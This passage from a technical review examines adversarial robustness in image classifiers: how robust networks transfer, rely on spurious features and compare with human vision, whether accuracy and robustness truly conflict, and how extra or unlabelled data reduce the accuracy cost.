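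Burgert and colleagues tested no adversarially trained models, so their result corrects the usual description of standard networks only. The comparisons between standard and robust networks on silhouettes and repainted pictures still hold, because both were tested on the same images. Burgert and colleagues also found that a modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62%, so even without adversarial training, a network can learn to use shape more as people do.

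Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made many individual units in their networks respond to simple colours and textures instead of objects, and to fewer kinds of input. A robust network that prefers outlines must therefore recognise them by combining simple parts, not by storing whole shapes. Units that respond to fewer kinds of input would also fit Gorton and Lewis's superposition account, in which a robust network stores fewer features in the same space.

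### Adapting robust models to new tasks

In transfer learning, engineers adapt a network trained on a large dataset to a task with less data. More accurate ImageNet networks usually adapt better, which suggests that robust ones, which are less accurate, should do worse. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this on 12 image datasets. In the fixed-feature version, they kept the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its representation. In the full-network version, they continued training all the parameters on the new task. The scores below are accuracies on unaltered images from the new task.

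| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, the robust network had the higher average on all 12 tasks, though some differences were tiny. With full training, its advantage shrank to less than one point on average. Robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in a picture.

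Adversarial training can lower a network's accuracy on its original task while teaching it features that are more useful on other tasks. One architecture in the study scored 73.66% on ImageNet after standard training and 56.78% after adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 3, a loss of 16.9 points. When both versions were then fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the robust one scored 97.27% and the standard one 96.08%. Some of the lost ImageNet accuracy may have come from patterns that predict labels in ImageNet photographs but help little with other images.

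The lost accuracy still matters for transfer. Among networks trained with the same perturbation budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97). Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that raising robustness lowers accuracy, which cancels part of the gain.

The right amount of robustness also depends on the task. Salman and colleagues found that the best ℓ2 training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. They suspect image size is the reason. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block of about 7 by 7. A difference between two classes then covers many pixels, so a network that ignores small changes can still detect it. When the researchers shrank every dataset to 32 pixels before enlarging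 it, the budget's effect became much more similar across datasets. The largest gains in the table therefore come from coarse images, and tasks that depend on fine detail benefit only from mild robustness.

### Robust features can be spurious

A robust feature can be part of the background. Water behind a bird predicts that the bird is a duck, and no small perturbation can turn water into forest, so the water is a robust feature. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) calls such features spurious, because they correlate with the label without determining it, and calls features that do determine the label core features. The paper argues that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features.

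Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. A linear model can give the core feature a weight of 1 or give each feature a weight of 0.5, and its clean predictions will be the same. An attacker who can perturb the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε can shift the prediction by ε in the first case but only 0.71ε in the second, because the weight vector is shorter. Adversarial training therefore leads the model to use both features.

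An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the prediction by ε in both cases because the weights have the same sum, so relying on the spurious feature doesn't make the model more robust. It does if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one-third gives the same predictions, and the attacker can shift them by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained with ℓ2 attacks and half with ℓ∞. In one test, objects were pasted onto new backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than standard networks did. The ResNet-50 trained at the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard one. In a second test, with land and water birds on mismatched backgrounds,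 all the ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than standard ones.

The evidence for greater reliance on backgrounds is therefore strong for ℓ2 training and weak for ℓ∞ training, which most robustness benchmarks use. Robust networks also lost more accuracy than expected on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. But ObjectNet has unusual viewpoints and rotations as well as unusual backgrounds, so it can't show which of these caused the loss.

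Spurious features can raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the class. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. High robust accuracy on a benchmark may therefore depend partly on cues that would fail in a new setting.

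### Comparisons with human perception

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that robust networks use features closer to the ones people use, because training makes the networks ignore changes that people also ignore. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the idea by showing people images with the perturbations that fool a network, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

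Perturbations computed for a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected how people categorized images. Perturbations of the same size computed for a robust ResNet-50, trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, had a large effect. At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations aimed at a particular category led people to choose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A budget of 30 is ten times the training budget and would change each pixel value by about 8% of its range if spread evenly, so the result doesn't show that the usual small budgets fool people. People needed perturbations about twice as strong as the network did for the same effect.

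The experiment shows that robust networks and people share some features, but they can still have different boundaries between categories. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the range of images that a network assigns to a class with the range of real photographs of that class. They changed random noise until the network was more than 90% confident that it was, say, a cat, and then counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Images made this way for a standard CIFAR-10 network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range, but even the most robust accepted a much wider range than that of real photographs. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference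 from people, who would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a very noisy photograph.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared the category boundaries of robust models and people more directly. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people on about half of the pictures where it was made to disagree with another classifier (48.6% to 51.3%, depending on the classifier).

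That figure is weak evidence against the classifiers, because the average had to be 50%. Whichever label a person chose, it matched exactly one of the two classifiers. It is more informative that no classifier did much better than the others. A classifier with boundaries like people's would have matched their choices in most of its disagreements with other classifiers, since the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

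Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to expose the weaknesses of robust classifiers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

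## Could any classifier be both accurate and robust on real images?

The theorems that predict a conflict between accuracy and robustness apply only when classes overlap. If photographs of different classes never come close to one another, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and concluded that the tradeoff is not inherent. Their proof is sound, but distances within a dataset are not enough evidence about images in general to support that conclusion.

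### A classifier built from distances

Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, in whatever norm limits the attacker, and the attacker can move an image by at most r. For each class i, Yang and colleagues define a score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)}{r}$$

where Xᵢ is the set of all possible images of that class and dist is the distance from x to the nearest of them. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

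1. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class, so the correct score is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away and scores at least 2. The classifier is therefore right on every unaltered image.
2. Moving the image by up to r changes its distance to any class by at most r, so each score changes by at most 1.
3. After the attack, the correct score is at most 1 and every other score is at least 1. The answer stays the same, apart from a possible tie at the exact limit.

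The second step limits how fast the scores can change. A function has local Lipschitz constant L around a point if moving a short distance d from that point changes its output by at most L·d. Here L is 1/r. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so r is half that, 0.106, and L is about 9.4. An attack of size 8/255 can then raise the correct class's score from 0 to at most 0.30, while the other classes' scores stay above 1.70.

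Standard networks change much faster near an image. Yang and colleagues estimated an average constant of 426 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 26 for an adversarially trained one. (These figures add up the changes in all ten outputs, so they aren't directly comparable with 9.4.)

### The measured distances

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image of a different class. As a control, they repeated the search after giving the images random labels. The table shows the smallest ℓ∞ distance in each case, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

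| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Between training images | From test to training images | Between training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, the smallest distance exceeds 2ε in every dataset. Two of these budgets are small, but the result also holds at the more common budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet.

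Yang and colleagues left a handful of images out of these figures. They removed three of the 73,257 SVHN examples, because one picture appears twice, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", and another is noisy and has a plainly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet they set aside three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy ones. No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture with conflicting labels, but so few cases could lower accuracy by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

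### Are training methods at fault?

If a perfect classifier exists, there must be a reason training doesn't find it. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, mainly because robust networks do much worse on new images than on their training images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images and 83.5% on test images. Against ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The standard network's clean accuracy dropped less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images.

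They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. They tried it with several methods, including TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on a picture and its perturbed copy. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.8% to 93.5% and its robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%. The CIFAR-10 network was still about nine points less accurate on clean pictures than a standard one with dropout.

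The gap between training and test accuracy shows that the network could fit most of the training images robustly, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict on those images. It doesn't show that better methods would close the gap, because too little training data would produce the same pattern.

### A finite sample can hide an overlap

The random-label control weakens the argument from distances. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different random labels are still 0.125 apart, twice the distance the theorem needs. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled images too, yet no classifier could predict a new image's random label better than chance.

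The true labels also make little difference to the average distance. A CIFAR-10 training image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image of another class, compared with 0.476 when the labels are random. Most of the separation therefore arises because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they show.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images and that they measured only a sample. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare because they found none in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should both be possible on those sets.

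But a distribution can pass the same check even when accuracy and robustness provably conflict. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06. In a sample of 50,000 examples from this task, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair with different labels will almost certainly be more than 4 apart, because among 10,000 noisy features at least one nearly always differs by that much. The theorem requires a separation of only 0.12. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the classes in this task overlap, unlike those in their datasets, but measuring distances in a sample of that size could not reveal the overlap.

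Photographs are far more structured than this artificial noise, and their classes may be separate, but distances between sampled images can't show whether they are.

### Lower bounds from optimal transport

A second line of work computes the lowest error that any classifier could have under attack on a given set of images. If two images of different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, so a classifier can be right about at most one of them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this observation to calculate the lowest error exactly for two classes.

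Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, matching an image with one of the other class costs nothing if the attacker can make them identical, and 1 otherwise. With k images in each class, a computer finds the largest number m of free matches that use no image twice. Every match forces at least one error, so

$$\text{lowest possible robust error}=\frac{m}{2k}$$

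and a theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier achieves this. If 200 such matches exist among 2,000 images of each class, for example, no classifier can have an error below 5%.

Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and horses in the usual numbering. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the bound was zero until the budget reached about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. The full training set has ten classes and many more images, and its closest pair implies that conflicts begin at a budget of 0.106, which is roughly half that threshold but still more than three times the usual budget.

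*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where conflicts can involve several images at once. Suppose there are three equally likely images, each from a different class, and an attacker can make any two of them identical. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier can be right only a third of the time.

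These larger conflicts hardly matter on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four in the training set, but including them didn't change the lower bound. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024), García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues also found that one can safely ignore the larger groups.

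The CIFAR-10 bound is zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2, so it must also be zero at the usual budget of 0.5. The best certified models that Dai and colleagues found had errors of 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2. The distance between images of different classes therefore doesn't explain the errors of current models on these datasets.

Like the measured distances, a bound of zero applies only to the images used in the calculation. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the bound for the true distribution may be above zero at high budgets. It therefore also computes bounds for a distribution that surrounds each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise. Those bounds depend on the width of the clouds, which the data don't determine.

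### Ambiguous pictures

A blurred picture of an animal that could be a cat or a dog has no robustly correct label, and such pictures set a minimum error for every classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the lowest possible error under attack is greater than the Bayes error, which is the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier on unaltered inputs. The error is greater under attack because an attacker can alter a picture that is slightly more likely to be a cat so that "dog" becomes the better answer.

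It is less clear how many pictures are like this. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites a dataset in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, and reports that over a third of the images can receive uncertain labels. But a few dissenting answers are enough to make a label uncertain, so many of these labels may still be predictable. The best standard model agrees with 99.5% of the test labels. Unless its designers tuned it to the test set, unpredictable labels can account for only about half a percentage point of clean error. Ambiguity could lower the best possible robust accuracy by more than that, but calculating the amount requires estimating the distribution of images.

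### Existing is not the same as being learnable

Even if the perfect classifier exists, a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. The distance construction needs every possible image of each class, and the real classes have no known formula. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks on the test images as well. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary wide network then reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under PGD. So a network of that size can be correct and robust around these particular images, at least when it has been trained on them.

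*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some well-separated classes, a network needs exponentially more parameters to be robust on new data than on its training data. The requirement is much smaller if the data vary in only a few independent ways, as many researchers believe photographs do. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that networks of practical size can be robust on new data, but it doesn't prove that robust image classifiers must be impractically large. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to robust generalisation, and emphasises the amount of training data.

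### When the perturbation changes the true label

All the arguments so far assume that a perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged. If the perturbation does change the correct label, a formally robust model still gives its original answer, which is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

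The problem arises because norms measure visual similarity badly. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model that resists every change of that size must give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label, while a model that is robust only to smaller changes may change its label because of harmless noise. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing a distance measure that always matches people's judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

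They tested how often this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to look more like it, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered and original digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

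| ℓ∞ budget | New label, altered by program | New label, altered by hand | Standard network agrees with people | Robust network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only the pictures that people gave a new label, a few dozen at most. The robust network, trained against PGD at a budget of 0.3, was wrong on all of them at that budget. Networks trained at larger budgets generally did worse, and even training at a budget below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable than standard training did.

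A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't help, because it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, whether or not people still agree with it. One certified model had a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, its labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time.

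MNIST also shows that separation in a dataset can be misleading. Its closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so by the distance argument a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on them at the usual budget of 0.3. But for at least a fifth of the test images in the study, a change within that budget was enough to make people see a different digit. MNIST contains only centred, upright digits in nearly pure black and white, while people can also read the faint grey digits that an attacker draws. A network can misclassify these faint digits without losing any clean accuracy, because the dataset doesn't contain any.

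The problem is probably much smaller for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10 and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Both are at least three times the usual 8/255, though some researchers have trained defences at 32/255.

### Does human vision prove that there is no conflict?

The human brain seems to be a classifier that is both accurate and robust, since people recognise photographs well and tiny pixel changes rarely fool them. But human judgement also defines success, and researchers limit the pixel changes to sizes that shouldn't alter what a person sees. Human robustness within those limits is therefore partly built into the test.

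When the budget is too large, even people fail the formal test. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, the program changed people's answers on at least 37% of digits, so their robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 63%. People were right to change their answers, but the certified model still scores higher, with a proven robust accuracy of 87%.

The argument also assumes that people classify unaltered pictures as accurately as the best standard networks do, but Tsipras and colleagues noted that on some benchmarks they don't. Human vision is good evidence that a classifier can be robust at roughly human accuracy, but not that the best standard networks would keep their extra accuracy under robust training.

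## Would more data remove the cost?

Even if a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust on photographs, a network has to learn it from limited data. Robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, and with too few, robust training can raise the clean error even if every label is correct. On CIFAR-10, extra images have raised clean and robust accuracy together. But they also help standard networks, and at the usual perturbation budget they have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust networks without closing it.

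### Robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples that standard and robust learning need. It uses two equally common classes with normal distributions. In a simple version, each of d features averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise whose standard deviation is proportional to d^(1/4). The label is then hard to predict from a single feature but can be predicted almost perfectly from all of them together.

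One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy in this model. The learner multiplies the example by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as the weights. To reach 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε, the learner can average such products over a number of examples proportional to

$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

provided ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. No other method can do much better. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost one half, however much computation it uses.

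The weights from a single example contain all of its noise. On a clean input, the effects of the noisy weights mostly cancel out, but an ℓ∞ attacker can make them add up. With 10,000 features, a noise level of 5 and an attack budget of 0.25, one example gives over 99.9% clean accuracy but only about 47% robust accuracy. Three examples raise the robust accuracy to about 99%. With 100 million features and a noise level of 50, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes about 120 examples.

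The lower bound holds for every method because a few noisy examples reveal little about each feature's average. The attacker can compute the best estimate of these averages from the training data and subtract it from new inputs. If the estimate is within the perturbation budget, no one who knows only the training data can then tell the two classes apart.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is enough. MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed. On CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference.

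Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These results explain why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but not why robust training should lower clean accuracy.

### How correct labels can raise the clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed that limited data can also produce that loss. They studied linear regression without noise, where the true weights make no errors on clean or perturbed inputs, so the conflict in the earlier theorems can't arise. Robust training can still raise the clean error, as an example with three features shows.

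Suppose the correct output is the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10. Many sets of weights fit a small training set, and the learning rule selects the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Theorists often use this minimum-norm rule as a simple model of which solution training reaches when a large network can fit the data in many ways.

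1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. It fixes the third weight at 1 and gives no information about the others, so the rule sets them to zero. The first weight is wrong by 1, and the average squared error on clean inputs is 1 × 1² = 1.
2. Add a perturbed copy, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Its correct output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as before, but the current weights give 0.9.
3. To fit both examples, the first two weights must add up to 1. The shortest solution is 0.5 each.
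4. The new predictor no longer changes its output under this perturbation. But its first two weights are both wrong by 0.5, so the clean error is 1 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75.

(Raghunathan and colleagues add the point (1, 1, 0) instead, which imposes the same condition on the weights.)

The minimum-norm rule splits the correction equally because it treats all weights alike. But a mistake in the second weight adds ten times as much clean error as the same mistake in the first. With these true weights, the perturbed copy raises the clean error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

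Their first theorem gives the change in clean error for any such problem. The training data leave part of the true weights undetermined. Let v be the portion of this part that the perturbed examples reveal, w the portion that stays hidden, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. Then

$$\text{error before}-\text{error after}=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative, but the second can be, because fitting the new examples can also move the predictor in directions where it was already right. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75.

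Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which is enough to rule out harm:

- All features are uncorrelated and have the same variance.
- The training examples and their perturbed copies together determine every weight.
- There is only one extra example, and it adds information only along a principal direction of the data (an eigenvector of Σ).

More data can meet the second condition. Once the examples determine every weight, the minimum-norm rule has nothing left to choose.

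The same thing happens when one fits a smooth curve to a staircase. With a few ordinary points, one on each step, the smoothest curve is a straight line, and it also predicts the later steps well. Adding perturbed copies of these points shows that each step is flat. The smoothest curve through all the points then flattens out after the last one and misses the later steps by a wide margin. This theory proves that too little data can reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the loss on photographs comes from too little data.

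### Does the gap grow or shrink?

Experiments on training-set size seem to give conflicting results. Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added examples, this gain shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy most with few images, and the reduction shrank as they added more. They suggest that it could disappear with unlimited data.

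The two studies nearly agree on the full CIFAR-10 training set. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with equal weight on clean and perturbed images, Tsipras and colleagues measured a loss of 2.1 points of clean accuracy and Raghunathan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.9. The studies' results differ mainly on small training sets, partly because of the datasets. A digit stays readable after large pixel changes, so learning to ignore such changes helps a network that has seen few digits. Tsipras and colleagues found a weaker benefit on photographs and suggest that ignoring small pixel changes matters less there.

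The budgets and networks differ as well. Tsipras and colleagues usually trained CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255. Raghunathan and colleagues used at most 2/255 in this experiment, because their small network couldn't fit the perturbed images at larger budgets. Their result is therefore weak evidence about 8/255, where the loss of clean accuracy is much larger. Unlimited data is also a long extrapolation from 50,000 images.

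In theory, the gap can grow and then shrink as training data increases. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), Chen, Min and colleagues proved this for two normally distributed classes. Their learner keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the average score for the correct label. Standard training sets each feature's weight to 1 or −1, matching the sign of the feature's average in the training data. Robust training does the same if that average is larger in magnitude than the attacker's budget; otherwise, it sets the weight to zero.

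For one feature with a true average of 1 and a noise level of 2, the clean scores of the standard and robust classifiers differ as follows.

| Training examples | Gap at budget 0.5 | Gap at budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At a budget of 0.5, a few more examples help standard training first, because it only has to learn the feature's direction. Robust training also has to learn that the feature's average exceeds 0.5, and the gap closes once it has enough examples to do so. At a budget of 1.5, the attacker can reverse the feature, and more examples only make this clearer. The robust classifier stops using the feature, and the gap approaches 1, the feature's entire contribution.

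With many features, the gap that remains after unlimited data comes from the features whose averages are below the budget. More data would therefore remove the part of the gap that comes from learning robust features too slowly, but not the part that comes from giving up non-robust ones. However, the proof is about scores, not accuracy. A classifier that drops a useful feature has a lower score but may still label every input correctly using the others.

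In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) used the same model to study the robust classifier's own clean loss. If the budget exceeds every feature's average, more data eventually raise this loss. With few examples, a useful feature's noisy average sometimes exceeds the budget by chance, so the classifier keeps the feature, but it drops the feature once it has more data. Raghunathan and colleagues object that such budgets are large enough to change the correct answer. Min and colleagues also report that, for budgets slightly below the averages, the clean loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data are added.

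That temporary rise is doubtful. If one solves the training problem as they state it, the robust classifier's clean loss falls steadily at every budget below the averages. The long-run gap that Chen and colleagues give for large budgets is also twice the one in the table. A gap that large would require a weight of −1 on the dropped feature, although a weight of zero has a lower adversarial loss. Doubling the gap doesn't affect when it grows or shrinks, so their main conclusion stands, but it would produce the temporary rise that Min and colleagues describe. (Both papers also say that robust learning in the model of Schmidt and colleagues needs a number of examples proportional to d, whereas the theorem has √d.)

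None of these results directly contradicts the others. With little data, robust training can have higher clean accuracy than standard training if robustness is a useful hint, as on MNIST. As data is added, standard training can improve faster and pull ahead, and the gap can later shrink as robust training catches up. How far it shrinks depends on whether the accurate classifier needs features that the attacker can reverse.

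### Robust self-training

Labelled photographs are expensive, but unlabelled ones are plentiful. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used them in a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of extra images.
3. Train a robust network on both sets, treating the guessed labels as correct.

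The standard network is fragile, but it only has to label unaltered images, which it does well. Carmon and colleagues proved that training on such labels works in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. With enough unlabelled examples, a learner can reach 99.9% robust accuracy using only as many labelled examples as a moderately accurate standard classifier needs. Wrong guesses shorten the average of the examples labelled this way, but it still points in nearly the right direction as long as most guesses are correct. Their proof uses 72 times as many unlabelled examples as fully supervised learning needs labelled ones, and this factor doesn't grow with the number of features. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for normal distributions.

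Experiments confirm that robust training mainly needs more images, not more labels. Carmon and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points using 531,000 extra SVHN images with their labels removed. Restoring the true labels added at most one point. On CIFAR-10, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

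Raghunathan and colleagues proved a stronger result about clean error for noiseless linear regression. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard predictor that supplied the labels, and its robust error equals its clean error. Among the predictors that resist every perturbation, the method chooses the one whose outputs on real inputs are closest to the standard predictor's.

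In the three-feature example, the first two weights must still add up to 1. In the unlabelled inputs, the second feature varies more than the first, so changing its weight alters the outputs more. Robust self-training therefore sets the weights to 10/11 and 1/11 instead of 0.5 each. The clean error falls to 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard predictor and 2.75 for ordinary robust training.

On CIFAR-10, both teams added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. The results below are for PGD training and TRADES, which penalises unstable outputs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

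| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra images raised clean accuracy by more than 4 points and robust accuracy by at least 7 with both PGD training and TRADES. The accuracy cost fell by less than clean accuracy rose, because the standard network also improved. When the standard and robust networks are trained on the same images, the cost falls from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 10.3 to 6.7 for TRADES.

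The PGD figures probably overstate the effect of the data. The original PGD network trained only on perturbed images, while the self-trained one gave clean images half the weight. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, that change alone raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points at this budget. It also lowered robust accuracy, so it can't explain the 12.7-point gain in robust accuracy, which most likely came from the extra images.

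Both the extra images and their guessed labels matter. Carmon and colleagues also tried using the extra images without labels, solely to make the network's outputs stable. This method's robust accuracy was 56.5%, slightly above that of TRADES alone, but its clean accuracy was only 83.2%.

At smaller perturbation budgets, the loss of clean accuracy seems to disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network that reached 94.63% clean accuracy with standard training. At a budget of 2/255, adversarial training lowered this to 92.69%. Robust self-training raised it to 95.15% and also raised robust accuracy from 77.87% to 83.50%. At 1/255, the self-trained network reached 95.58% clean accuracy.

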